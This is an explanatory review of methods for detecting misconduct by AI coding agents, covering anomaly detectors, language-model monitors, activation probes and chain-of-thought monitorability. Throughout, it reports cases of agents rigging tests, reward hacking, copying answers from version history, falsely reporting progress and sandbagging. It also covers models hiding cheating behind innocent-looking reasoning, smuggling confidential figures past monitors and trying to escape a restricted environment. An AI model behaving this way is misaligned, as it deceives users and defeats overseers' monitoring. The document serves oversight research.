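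4. For a new session, TraceAegis first checks whether the order of calls in each unit has occurred before, and then whether the rule's conditions hold.

If the agent suggests a department before looking up the symptoms, the session fails the check on order. If it follows the normal order but sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department, the session fails the check on conditions.

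Liu and colleagues tested this on the clinic agent and on one that files purchase requests for a car manufacturer. They generated 1,300 normal sessions and 300 abnormal ones for each agent. Half of the abnormal sessions had calls in an order that did not occur in normal use, and the other half had a familiar order but content that didn't fit. As a baseline, they gave the sessions to language models without TraceAegis's rules. The scores below are F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, for three of the five models they tried.

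| Language model | Clinic, model alone | Clinic, with TraceAegis | Purchasing, model alone | Purchasing, with TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 0.666 | 0.814 | 0.512 | 0.739 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.865 | 0.948 | 0.648 | 0.936 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.850 | 0.965 | 0.842 | 0.932 |

The rules helped every model. With DeepSeek-V3 on the clinic agent, TraceAegis caught 148 of the 150 abnormal sessions that followed a familiar order, while the model alone caught 113. Without the levels, F1 fell from 0.965 to 0.756 because the rules mixed several departments together in one pattern.

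The comparison leaves out classical detectors, however, so it's unclear how much of this a top-*g* rule would have achieved. The scores also make the system look more useful than it would be in everyday use. The published precision, recall and accuracy are consistent only if about half of the test sessions were abnormal, and they imply that TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3 wrongly flagged about 3.3% of the normal clinic sessions. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 sessions in real use are abnormal. At the same rates, TraceAegis would flag 96 of those and about 330 normal ones, so fewer than one flag in four would be correct.

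Liu and colleagues also ran a trial at a technology company, where an internal team attacked an agent that looks for security flaws in code. In one attack, instructions hidden in a configuration file made the agent write its report before it had finished checking the code. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 crafted attacks of this general kind (94.3%).

All of these agents follow a fairly fixed workflow, while a coding agent's workflow varies with the task. It may read one file or thirty before it edits anything, and "run tests, read file, edit, run tests" is a normal order whether or not the test is rigged. To catch step 8, TraceAegis would need a rule about the content, such as "a failing test leads to an edit of the source". That rule would raise the same false alarm as before when a user asks for new tests.

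Detectors that read reasoning are harder to find. Wang and colleagues' survey of agent logs covers nine studies of anomaly detection. Three reduce a session to measured signals. Two of these learn from earlier runs which combinations of features, such as timing, order and data flow, accompany failures or hidden backdoors. The third looks for repeated calls with almost the same content, a clue that an agent is stuck in a loop. The other six studies keep more of the session's content, and most give it to a language model along with the task's goals or some safety requirements. These six are closer to monitors with a written definition of misconduct than to detectors like DeepLog.

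Wang and colleagues describe the inputs to these nine detectors as messages, tool calls, outputs, call patterns and interaction histories. Their comparison has no category for reasoning traces, so some of the detectors may still read reasoning, and a full session history may well include some. But few logging systems record reasoning, so developers of detectors that read it have little reasoning text to work with.

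The survey also shows that most of these detectors are far from being able to stop an action. Only four of the nine can produce a result while the agent is still working. Three can point to a particular agent or step, and the rest judge the session as a whole. A warning after step 10 that something in the session was abnormal would still help the shop, but the agent would already have changed the test.

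### Misconduct that nobody had described

Anomaly detection is worth using despite its many false alarms, mainly because it can find things that no one thought to look for. Hodoscope, the tool by Zhong and colleagues, is the clearest example, although it works on tool calls rather than reasoning.

Hodoscope doesn't look for rare actions. It compares groups of sessions, such as those of several models on the same tasks. After a language model has summarised every action and an embedding model has turned the summaries into vectors, the software places the vectors on a flat map, with similar actions close together. For each group *g* it then estimates a density *f*, which is high where the group has many actions. The score of a point *p* on the map is

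Δ_g(*p*) = *f*_g(*p*) − (average of *f*(*p*) over the other groups)

A high score means that this group takes the actions in that region much more often than the other groups do. Hodoscope marks such regions in red, and a person clicks on a few points to read the actions behind them. The color does not indicate whether the actions are wrong.

Zhong and colleagues used it on Commit0, a benchmark that removes code from a software project and asks agents to write it again. The map for one model, MiniMax-M2.5, had a distinctive cluster of commands that read the project's version history. The benchmark's maintainers had left the original code in that history, and the agent was finding and copying it. After the maintainers closed the loophole, MiniMax-M2.5's score dropped from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 points each.

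A detector of rare events might well have missed this copying, because it was common for MiniMax-M2.5 and unusual only in comparison with the other models. When Zhong and colleagues drew the model's actions at random, they needed only about six on average to reach the first case, so roughly one action in six must have involved copying. With Hodoscope's ranking, the first action was a case of copying.

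The gain was larger in two tests on known problems. The first used coding tasks that an agent can only pass by cheating, and the second used sessions in which a model had looked up future fixes in the version history. With Hodoscope's ranking, the first confirmed case appeared after about four actions in the first test and three in the second, compared with 91 and 29 in random order. Without the comparison between groups, the first test took 62 actions on average, with a very large spread. Without the summaries, the second test took 31.

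The shop could use the same approach to compare its agent's sessions before and after a model update. If the share of test edits rises from 3% to 30%, the difference will stand out on the map, even though a retrained predictor would treat the edits as normal. Someone still has to read the examples and decide whether the new edits are legitimate. If both versions rig tests equally often, the two densities cancel out and the map won't show the rigging.

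An operator can also look for anomalies by starting from the effects of an agent's behaviour. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a search at OpenAI in which language models picked out ChatGPT conversations where the user's mood got worse, then assessed whether something ChatGPT did could have caused it. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's published rules for its models. In one, ChatGPT promised to work on a task in the background, which it couldn't do, and kept reporting progress while the user waited for hours.

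This search needs no reasoning traces or list of known faults, but it does need someone to complain. The shop's customers are unlikely to complain about paying 16.95 instead of 16.96.

Once someone has described a new kind of misconduct, other monitors can look for it directly. Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 one of the version-history lookups and asked it to judge the action. The model called it a routine step, and recognised the problem only after they gave it a report explaining the exploit. In the tests with impossible coding tasks, they added examples found with Hodoscope to the instructions of several language-model monitors. This raised the weaker monitors' chance of ranking a bad case above a harmless one by up to 6.5 percentage points.

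## Scoring risk with a second model that reads the trace

A language-model monitor receives part of an agent's record and a written description of misconduct, and returns a score for how well the record fits the description. Unlike the event predictor, it can take the user's request into account. It can also check the agent's arithmetic. In the shop's case, 15% off 19.95 is 16.9575, which rounds to 16.96, so the error was in the code, not the test.

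### What the monitor receives and returns

Many of these monitors are ordinary language models with a long prompt. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) includes one for an agent that works in a team chat. Software fills in the operator's instructions to the agent, the task, the action the operator forbids and some of the history. Then come a list of warning signs and a request for the monitor's reasoning and a suspicion score from 0 to 10. The shop's version might look like this:

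| Part of the prompt | Content |
|---|---|
| Operator's rules | The agent may edit any file in the pricing project |
| Task | Make the failing test pass |
| Record to judge | Steps 1 to 8, with reasoning, tool calls and results |
| Misconduct | Changing a test so that it passes while the program is still wrong |
| Not misconduct | Mentioning a shortcut without taking it; updating a test that is out of date |
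| Evidence | Quote the lines that support the judgement |
| Score | 0 for no sign of misconduct, 10 for a clear case |

The excerpt has to be long enough to include step 3, which gives the original price and the discount. With step 8 alone, the monitor would see one number replace another and couldn't tell which was right.

The definition also has to include or exclude failed attempts, such as when the agent mistypes the new value and the test still fails. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *HACKTRACE* that this choice matters a great deal. They collected 173,561 sessions in which a small model, Qwen3-8B, worked on programming problems, often with permission to edit the tests. They trained some detectors to recognise any attempted shortcut, and others to recognise only shortcuts that passed the visible tests while the program failed hidden ones. On the problems with editable tests,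 the detectors trained on successful cheating ranked attempts poorly, scoring between 0.13 and 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Those trained on attempts scored between 0.96 and 0.998. Scores can fall below chance because the success labels marked failed shortcuts as good behaviour. Although these detectors were trained rather than prompted, a prompt that describes only successful cheating could leave the same gap.

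*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used two kinds of prompt. With one, the monitor gave only a verdict. With the other, it also had to quote its evidence whenever it found misconduct. Quotes are useful because ordinary software can check that the quoted words are in the record and a reviewer can go straight to them, though the monitor may still have misread them.

Here is how a good monitor might score step 8 of the shop's session and three variations on it (the scores are invented):

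| What the agent did | Evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Doubted the new price, then edited the test | "16.96 does look like the right price", then the edit | 9 |
| Wrote only "Update the test to match current behaviour", then made the same edit | The edit, and the monitor's own result of 16.9575 | 7 |
| Wrote step 7 as before, then repaired `pricing.py` | None, since it didn't take the shortcut | 1 |
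| Edited the test after the user said that the shop now rounds prices down | None, since the user's message justifies the edit | 1 |

If the shop sets its alert threshold at 6, the monitor flags both rigged tests and neither of the honest sessions. To get the warning before the edit, the shop could run the monitor right after step 7. But the sessions in the first and third rows are identical up to that point, so the monitor would have to give them the same score, perhaps 5. The shop would then have to choose between missing the rigged test and interrupting the honest repair.

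Real monitors make more mistakes than this. Yang and colleagues tested 22 models on 3,010 samples, which paired each case of misconduct with a harmless counterpart for the same request. For most of the models, fewer misses came with more false alarms, and open models missed more misconduct than proprietary ones. The team also trained a small model on 153,581 further examples, mostly of misconduct that is easy to produce. It got better at recognising similar misconduct, but not reliably better at recognising strategies it had never seen. A monitor's definition of misconduct therefore needs regular additions, which is one reason to keep running exploratory tools like Hodoscope alongside the monitor.

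### Ranking, thresholds and calibration

Suppose a monitor gives five harmless steps the scores 1, 1, 2, 4 and 8, and four bad steps the scores 3, 6, 7 and 9. There are 20 ways to pair a bad step with a harmless one, and the bad step has the higher score in 16 of them. This fraction, 16/20 or 0.80, measures how well the monitor ranks bad steps above harmless ones. It is called AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from the highest score to the lowest. With a threshold of 6, for example, the monitor catches three of the four bad steps and flags one of the five harmless ones.

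AUROC averages over every threshold, including many that no operator could use in practice. If a monitor ranks 95% of harmless steps below every bad step but ranks the other 5%, perhaps honest updates to old tests, above every bad step, its AUROC is 0.95. But an operator who can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of harmless steps would catch no bad steps with it.

Gao (2026) reports a similar result in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*. The experiment used activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal numerical states instead of its text. After an agent received a tool result containing malicious instructions, the probe had to predict whether the agent would carry them out in each of ten attempts. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold fixed in advance for a 5% false alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the instructions at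 least once. Two other monitors, with thresholds set for a 10% false alarm rate, had rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on new cases. Gao had planned for at least 40 bad cases and considers the test too small to be conclusive. On a larger benchmark about high-stakes requests, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.957 caught 64% of the bad cases at a threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate.

An operator therefore needs to know the true positive rate at the false positive rate they can tolerate, and needs enough harmless cases to set the threshold. Suppose the operator sets the threshold at the highest score among *m* independent harmless cases. The chance of drawing a sample that puts the threshold where the true false positive rate is above 5% is at most 0.95ᵐ. This falls below 5% at *m* = 59, so Gao gives 59 as the minimum for certifying a 5% rate with 95% confidence. A 1% rate needs 299 cases. The operator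 must also decide whether a case is a single step or a whole session, since false positives add up over a long session.

A monitor has good **calibration** if its scores can be read as probabilities, so about 70% of the steps it scores at 70% are bad. This is a separate property from ranking. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes the usual measure, expected calibration error. The evaluator sorts predictions into bins, finds the gap between the average prediction and the actual share of bad cases in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin. Suppose one bin holds 80 steps with an average prediction of 10%, and 5% of them are bad, while a second holds 20 steps with an average prediction of 70%, and 50% of them are bad. The error is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.08.

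Operators can often repair calibration afterwards. *NEXUS* (2026), a safety system for agents that use tools, does it with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to cases whose outcomes are known:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*as* + *b*))

Here *s* is the raw score, *p* is the corrected probability, and the fit determines *a* and *b*. When *a* is positive, the curve preserves the order of the scores, so the AUROC doesn't change. Calibration is also a poor measure of usefulness. If one step in 10,000 is bad, a monitor that scores every step 0.01% is perfectly calibrated but catches none of the bad steps.

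A risk score calibrated on one dataset will overstate the risk where misconduct is rarer. Half of the samples in AutoMonitor-Bench are bad, so a calibrated score of 90% is nine times as common among bad samples as among harmless ones. If that ratio holds but only one step in 10,000 is bad, the odds that a step with that score is bad are 9 to 9,999, or a probability of about 0.09%.

### A hundred bad steps in a million

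Suppose the shop's agents take one million steps in a month and 100 of them are bad. A monitor with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% will flag 90 of the bad steps and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Someone who reads all 10,089 alerts will find about one bad step for every 112 alerts.

The general formula for precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is

precision = (π × TPR) / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

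where π is the share of steps that are bad, and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. When π is tiny, the false positive rate largely decides the result. Raising the true positive rate from 90% to 100% would add just ten correct alerts. For half of the alerts to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one harmless step in 11,000. By Gao's formula, certifying a threshold that strict would take about 33,000 independent harmless steps.

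Computer security has had this problem for decades. Stefan Axelsson described it in 2000 for intrusion detection systems, and Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, complains that the field still doesn't understand how low the false alarm rate has to be. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious commands that produced far more false positives than its developers had expected, which they later attributed to the base rate.

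A second stage helps a lot if it is independent of the first. Suppose another monitor with the same error rates checks only the 10,089 flagged steps. It keeps 90% of the 90 bad steps, which is 81, and 1% of the 9,999 harmless ones, which is about 100. Nearly half of the remaining alerts are correct, but the second monitor misses nine bad steps that the first one caught. Since the second monitor reads only about 1% of the steps, the shop can use a larger and slower model for it.

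"Independent" here means that when the first monitor wrongly flags a harmless step, the second is no more likely than usual to flag it too. Two similar models won't meet this condition. Suppose 1,000 of the 9,999 false alarms are legitimate updates to old tests that look exactly like rigging, and the second model wrongly flags all of them. Then about 1,100 false alarms remain instead of 100, and only about one alert in fifteen is correct. The second model's overall false positive rate can still be 1%, so testing each monitor separately would not reveal the problem.

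Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much models' errors overlap. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or has no bearing on another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent votes, where *k* is the number of models and *φ* is the correlation:

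*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

With this correlation, a panel of any size would provide the equivalent of at most about 2.6 independent votes. All nine models were wrong together on 51 of the 1,000 items, while independent models would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best single member.

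The figure of 2.2 may not carry over to monitors, because judging sentences is a different task from spotting misconduct. But there is good reason to expect monitors' errors to overlap too. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), errors correlate more strongly between models that share a developer or architecture, and also between models that are each accurate. Choosing a more accurate second monitor may therefore make its mistakes more similar to the first one's.

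A second stage that uses different evidence is more promising. For every flagged edit to a pricing test, the shop could run a short program that recalculates the price from the shop's written discount rules. The program doesn't read the trace, so it can't misread it. Its errors, such as applying an outdated discount rule, should be mostly unrelated to the language model's.

### Estimating what the monitor missed

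Alerts don't show how many bad steps the monitor missed, but the shop can estimate that number by reviewing a random sample of unflagged steps. If it reviews 5% of them and finds three bad ones, the estimate is 3 / 0.05 = 60 misses. Together with 90 correct alerts, this implies 150 bad steps, of which the monitor caught 60%, well below the 90% it may have caught in testing.

But an estimate based on only three misses is imprecise, and the usual 95% interval runs from about 12 to 175 misses. Finding none wouldn't prove much either, because a 5% sample would contain none of 60 misses about one time in 22 (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 4.6%).

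The estimate also assumes that the reviewer makes no mistakes. If the reviewer recognises only three-quarters of the bad steps they read, finding three implies 80 misses rather than 60. Marking harmless steps as bad can distort the estimate more. A 5% sample of the unflagged steps contains about 49,500 steps, so a reviewer who wrongly marks one harmless step in 10,000 would report about five bad steps even if the monitor had missed none. A second person should therefore check every step the reviewer marks as bad.

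Reading 49,500 steps at a minute each would also take 825 hours. The shop could save time by sampling more heavily where misses are likely, such as half of the steps with scores just below the threshold and 1% of the rest. Each miss found in the first group counts as 2 misses in the estimate, and each one in the second counts as 100. This works well if most misses score just below the threshold, but finding a single miss with a very low score would add 100 to the estimate.

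### Measuring how monitorable a model is

A monitor can fail because it reads badly or because the trace doesn't contain what it needs. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced a set of 13 evaluations, covering 24 environments, that researchers can use to compare both monitors and the models they monitor. OpenAI defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. The evaluations are of three kinds:

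- **Intervention.** Researchers change something in the agent's situation, such as adding a hint to a question, and test whether the monitor can find the reason for any change in behaviour.
- **Process.** The task has only a few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires certain theorems. Experts list the possible routes and the monitor has to work out which steps the model took.
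- **Outcome property.** The researchers can measure something about the result reliably, for example whether a program passed its tests by cheating. The monitor has to predict it from the reasoning or the actions.

The main metric is g-mean², which in its simplest form is the true positive rate multiplied by the true negative rate (one minus the false positive rate). A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0, because one of the two rates is 0.

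Some of the behavior seen after an intervention may have happened without it. Suppose the shop runs its pricing task 30 times as usual and 30 times with a comment in the test file, "Some expected values may be stale". The agent rigs the test in 3 of the ordinary runs and 18 of those with the comment. The comment's effect is 18/30 − 3/30 = 0.5, so it presumably caused about 15 of the 18 riggings. The metric adjusts for this so that it doesn't penalize a monitor for failing to find the comment's influence in the other three.

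Small effects can also be pure chance. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, found that this had distorted one of their own results. During a training run, a model seemed to become harder to monitor for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. The model had mostly stopped sandbagging, so the metric was scoring ordinary wrong answers as if they had a motive. The team now splits the runs for each problem at random, using 60% to check that the intervention has a clear effect and the rest to calculate the score. If it used the same runs for both, problems that passed the check by chance would inflate the score. With the new method, the later part of the training run had too few valid problems for the team to report a score. Other developers, including Beam's, have started to use the released tests (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026).

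A monitor can have a good g-mean² and still raise too many false alarms to be usable, because the metric gives false positives no extra weight when misconduct is rare. A monitor with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% scores 0.81, and so does one with rates of 81% and 0.01%. In the shop's million steps, the first would raise about 100,000 false alarms and the second about 100.

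OpenAI's main findings concern what makes reasoning easier to monitor:

Models that reason for longer tend to be easier to monitor. In almost every setting, a monitor did better with access to the reasoning than with actions and answers alone.

Larger and more capable monitors were also generally better at judging the same model, GPT-5 Thinking, and monitors that are reasoning models improved when they reasoned for longer. In a test on o4-mini, an earlier reasoning model, monitors improved faster with longer reasoning when they could read o4-mini's reasoning.

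**Follow-up questions** can give a monitor more evidence. After a model had answered, OpenAI asked it something like "Did you do something sketchy?" and gave the monitor the new reasoning as well. This generally improved monitorability, especially when the model had reasoned little the first time, and repeating the question improved it further. The gain was smaller when the monitor saw only the model's reply to the question and not its reasoning. OpenAI calls these results preliminary. The shop could save such questions for sessions its monitor has already flagged, since they require no extra work until someone asks them.

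OpenAI also trained a family of models of different sizes and compared them at equal capability. A small model that reasons at length can match a large one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. Using the small model takes more computing and sometimes means a small loss of capability, which OpenAI calls the **monitorability tax**. For the shop, this might mean running a smaller coding agent at a higher effort setting and waiting longer for each repair. But OpenAI trained each model only once, and one was a clear outlier, so the size of the tax is uncertain.

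In 2025, most leading reasoning models were fairly monitorable, but monitorability was very low on one test about sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Training did not noticeably reduce monitorability in two large reinforcement learning runs. Deliberately flawed training can give much worse results. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), models trained on rewards they could exploit never scored above 0.34 on g-mean².

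### Reading activations instead of text

Instead of reading the trace as text, a monitor can use a probe to get a risk score from the model's activations, the lists of numbers the model computes as it writes. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) compared probes with text monitors on harmful requests, such as how to smuggle drugs across a border. Both had to predict from the reasoning whether the final answer would be safe (a refusal) or unsafe.

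The text of a trace can be misleading about the final answer. In one case, a model wrote in its trace that smuggling was illegal and that it shouldn't provide methods, then listed some in its answer. Traces that looked harmful sometimes ended in a refusal.

Chan and colleagues built their probe as follows:

1. They ran open reasoning models on harmful requests and cut each trace off after every sentence, making the model answer from that point.
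2. An automated judge labelled each answer safe or unsafe.
3. They recorded the activations of the model's last layer at the end of each sentence, and compressed them to 50 numbers.
4. They fitted a logistic regression, which multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability.

The table shows F1 scores for a 7-billion-parameter model on three sets of harmful requests, with safe answers as the class to detect. The team trained ModernBERT, a text classifier, for the task and prompted GPT-4.1-nano to do it.

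| Method | StrongReject | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.1 |
| ModernBERT | 43.6 | 31.9 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 52.1 | 50.9 | 55.0 |
| Activation probe | 69.1 | 71.1 | 73.7 |

In a smaller test with 100 training examples and 60 test cases, the probe scored 62.1. Computer science graduate students scored 57.0, or 52.0 if they had studied the training examples first. Studying the examples apparently led them to rely on irrelevant clues, such as the length of the trace. The probe's lead over the students is not very convincing with only 60 test cases, but its lead over the text monitors in the table is much firmer.

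The probe also worked on unfinished reasoning. Its F1 score rose steadily from about 50 before any reasoning to between 75 and 80 at the end. Chan and colleagues judge that a reliable prediction requires about half of the trace. An operator could stop some harmful answers before the model begins writing them, but at the halfway point the probe would make noticeably more mistakes than at the end.

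Gao points out that a model computes its activations from its input, so anyone with the complete input and the model could in principle work out everything a probe reads. The activations make some of that information much easier to extract. A text monitor has only the words and must infer how this particular model tends to act on them.

Chan and colleagues tested only refusals, on open models that had received no further safety training after learning to reason. HACKTRACE, by Jiang and colleagues, is closer to the shop's problem. Its detector combines a coding agent's activations, read as the agent writes code, with simple features of the finished files, such as changes to the tests. On problems the detector had not seen, it ranked sessions with shortcuts above honest ones for the same problem with an average AUC of 0.997, and took only 8 milliseconds. But the problems came from programming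 contests, which supply correct tests, so an agent rarely has an honest reason to change an expected result. The shop's agent sometimes has one, and those cases are the most likely to cause false alarms.

A probe gives a score without a quotation or a reason, so a reviewer still has to read the trace. The probe could instead screen every step using little compute and pass the suspicious ones to a language-model monitor that cites its evidence. The shop could do this only with a model it runs itself, because building a probe requires access to the model's activations.

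## Reading the reasoning compared with filtering outputs and actions

The shop could also monitor only final answers and tool calls, which are easier to obtain than reasoning traces. A monitor that processes less text also costs less to run. The drawbacks of leaving out the reasoning depend on what information each kind of monitor receives and how early it receives it.

| Monitor | What it sees | When it can first raise an alarm | What it gets in the shop's session |
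|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | The final answer | After the work is done | "The failing test now passes" |
| Action-only monitor | The request, tool calls and results | When the agent proposes a call | The change from 16.96 to 16.95, and the price and discount from step 3 |
| Reasoning-only monitor | The request and the reasoning | While the model is still writing | The plan to change the test, and the doubt about it |
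| Full-context monitor | All of this | While the model is still writing | All ten steps |

OpenAI used the last three kinds of monitor to test GPT-6 Astra. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on those tests, quotes the definitions. All three monitors receive the model's inputs, and OpenAI's action-only monitor also gets the final answer. OpenAI runs full-context monitors on Astra in everyday use.

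The reasoning monitor's head start is smaller than it appears in the table. A model often writes its reasoning and its tool call in one response, as the shop's agent did at steps 7 and 8, so a harness may receive both at once. If the harness holds the call until a monitor has scored it, an action-only monitor can stop the edit too. Reasoning gives a longer warning only when the model plans ahead, for example by writing at step 4 that it will change the test if the function is hard to repair. Otherwise, the main advantage of reading the reasoning is that it may include the agent's reasons.

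An output filter runs after the other checks and has the least information. It works well when the answer itself is harmful, such as when it contains instructions for making a poison or another customer's address. In the shop's session the answer is true and contains nothing for the filter to flag.

### When reasoning and action disagree

Reasoning can look suspicious or innocent, and the action that follows can be harmful or harmless. The two narrower monitors make different mistakes in the four combinations:

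| Reasoning | Action | Example | Reasoning-only monitor | Action-only monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | Harmful | Step 7, then the edit to the test | Right | Right if the harm shows in the call |
| Suspicious | Harmless | Step 7, then a repair of `pricing.py` | False alarm | Right |
| Innocent | Harmful | "Update the test to match current behaviour", then the edit | Miss | Right if the harm shows in the call |
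| Innocent | Harmless | "The function should round", then a repair of `pricing.py` | Right | Right |

The output filter passes all four sessions, so it is wrong whenever the action is harmful.

A tool call can be harmful without looking harmful. Only a monitor that recalculates the price can detect that changing 16.96 to 16.95 is wrong. OpenAI's 2025 article on misbehaviour in reasoning models gives a harder example, in which an agent plants a bug somewhere in 10,000 lines of new code. The bug could be very hard to find from the code alone, but much easier for a monitor to find if the agent had written "Let's hack" in its reasoning beforehand.

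The same article includes a real case of innocent-looking reasoning before a harmful action. During training, OpenAI had penalised an agent whenever its reasoning looked incriminating. The agent wrote "Nothing problematic here", went through several possible causes of a failing test, and then replaced the test's check with a line that does nothing. Its reasoning mentioned adapting the test only in passing, as one of two options. OpenAI says the agent could avoid detection only because the monitor in that experiment had no access to its actions.

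OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the opposite case. When an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, worked on coding tasks that tempt a model to cheat, the monitor flagged some runs in which the model hadn't cheated. The reasoning in those runs looked suspicious because it described temporary hacks that the model later undid, or timing tricks.

The table has no column for a full-context monitor because its verdict depends on how it weighs the reasoning against the actions when they conflict. If it always relies on the more suspicious of the two, it catches both kinds of harmful session but also flags the agent that writes step 7 and then repairs the function. If it discounts a suspicious action because the reasoning looks innocent, it can miss a violation that an action-only monitor would have caught.

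### Why banned words suit outputs better than reasoning

Suppose the shop's agent also answers customers. The shop can block any reply that contains a full card number without knowing why the number is there. The harm comes from sending the text, so a filter that recognises the text can prevent it.

Reasoning mostly does harm through what the model does next, and a model often has to write about a bad option in order to reject it. An honest agent might write, "I could change the expected value to 16.95, but 16.96 is right, so I'll repair the function." A rule that searches for words about rigging tests could flag that sentence. A model warning someone about mixing cleaning products may have to work out which mixtures are toxic. An agent that looks for security flaws has to reason about attacks, so banning the topic would prevent it from doing its job.

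Suppose the agent mentions changing a test's expected value in 60 of 1,000 sessions. In 40 of these the test is out of date, in 15 the agent considers the shortcut and rejects it, and in 5 it rigs the test. A ban on the phrase would stop 55 harmless sessions to catch 5 bad ones. It would also miss any agent that wrote "match current behaviour" instead.

A developer could enforce such a ban through training, but the model might then keep cheating with cleaner reasoning, as the penalised agent above did. In its article on monitorability, OpenAI describes the trace as a private space and compares penalising its contents to punishing people for "thought crimes". For reasoning unfit to show to users, OpenAI suggests having a separate model summarise or clean up a copy for display. Monitors still read the unchanged original, and any word list applies to the cleaned copy.

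A monitor that reads reasoning therefore has to distinguish considering an option from choosing it. It often can't do so with confidence until the agent acts, which is a reason to show the monitor the action too.

### Where the reasoning helps

The clearest evidence comes from OpenAI's 2025 experiments with coding agents that had to make a program's tests pass. GPT-4o, an ordinary language model with a simple prompt, monitored a more advanced reasoning model during that model's training. One version of the monitor received only actions, such as code changes and commands, while the other also received the reasoning.

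During the training run, the agent discovered two cheats that worked in nearly every task. Each time, its cheating rate rose sharply until the engineers noticed and closed the loophole. OpenAI's chart compares the cheats caught by a monitor with access to the agent's reasoning and by one that saw only its actions. Both monitors caught many of the cheats, but the one with access to the reasoning caught many more. The share it missed and the action-only monitor caught is barely visible on the chart. In the research paper behind the article, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues report recall of about 95% with the reasoning and about 60% without it.

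The monitor with 95% recall saw the actions as well as the reasoning, so the experiment measures what reasoning adds to an action log. It doesn't show that reasoning could replace the log. The agent was also unusually explicit about its cheating.

In OpenAI's broader monitorability evaluations of 2025, monitors also did better when they could read the reasoning. The tests of GPT-6 Astra, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor, gave the same overall result. On average, monitors that could read the reasoning did much better than the action-only monitor, whether or not they also saw the actions.

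But the gap between them was smaller than it had been for GPT-5.6 Sol. The reasoning-only monitor did worse on Astra than on Sol at most trace lengths, and so did the monitor that read the full record, while the action-only monitor did better. OpenAI attributes most of the drop in the reasoning-only scores to Astra's shorter traces, which often omit or weaken the evidence a monitor needs. Some traces were nearly or completely empty, and a reasoning-only monitor given an empty trace can judge only from the request.

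Part of the drop remained even in long traces. One test measures whether a monitor can tell that a change to a health question affected the answer. The change shifted Astra's answers, but the rationale in its reasoning looked independent of the change. Astra's final answers mentioned the influence more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, which is one reason the action-only monitor improved.

The wording of a trace can mislead a monitor without hiding anything. On coding tasks that can't be completed without a forbidden workaround, GPT-5.6 Sol tended to say it was bypassing the constraint. Astra often described the same kind of workaround as ordinary modularisation (splitting code into separate parts). OpenAI doesn't consider this proof of deliberate concealment, but finds it consistent with more motivated reasoning.

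A better action-only score doesn't always mean better behaviour either. In ShadeArena, a test in which an agent does an ordinary task and a secret harmful one, both models smuggled the same confidential financial figures into a conference report. GPT-5.6 Sol hid them in places such as image data, captions and the first letters of lines. Astra usually put them in coded comments in the page's source, where they stood out. The action-only monitor caught Astra more often because Astra was worse at hiding the figures. It could catch a later model with the same intention and more skill less often.

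The value of reading the reasoning also depends on the type of misconduct. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that destructive behaviour still requires actions, so an action-only monitor can catch most of the worst cases. In one test, OpenAI had Astra try to escape from a restricted environment. When Astra reasoned little, it did well at evading a reasoning-only monitor but had great difficulty getting past an action monitor. Sandbagging is harder to detect from outputs, because a wrong answer looks the same whether the model can't solve the problem or won't. The commentary suggests that evaluators could still look for inconsistent results, such as failures on easy problems of a kind the model normally solves.

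### Where the reasoning hurts

Two results from late 2026 go the other way, and the differences are large.

The UK's AI Security Institute ran a security simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked the records of an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, for violations. It missed 19% of the records that contained a violation when it had only the actions. Exame reports that it missed 51% when it also had the full reasoning.

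OpenAI published the result in its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Exame, the card gives neither the number of records nor a reason for the drop. If both percentages come from the same set of records, the set must contain at least 37, because no smaller number gives 19% and 51% after rounding. A 32-point gap would be unlikely to arise by chance even with 37 independent records. But if the records came from many repeats of a few scenarios, the result could depend heavily on those scenarios.

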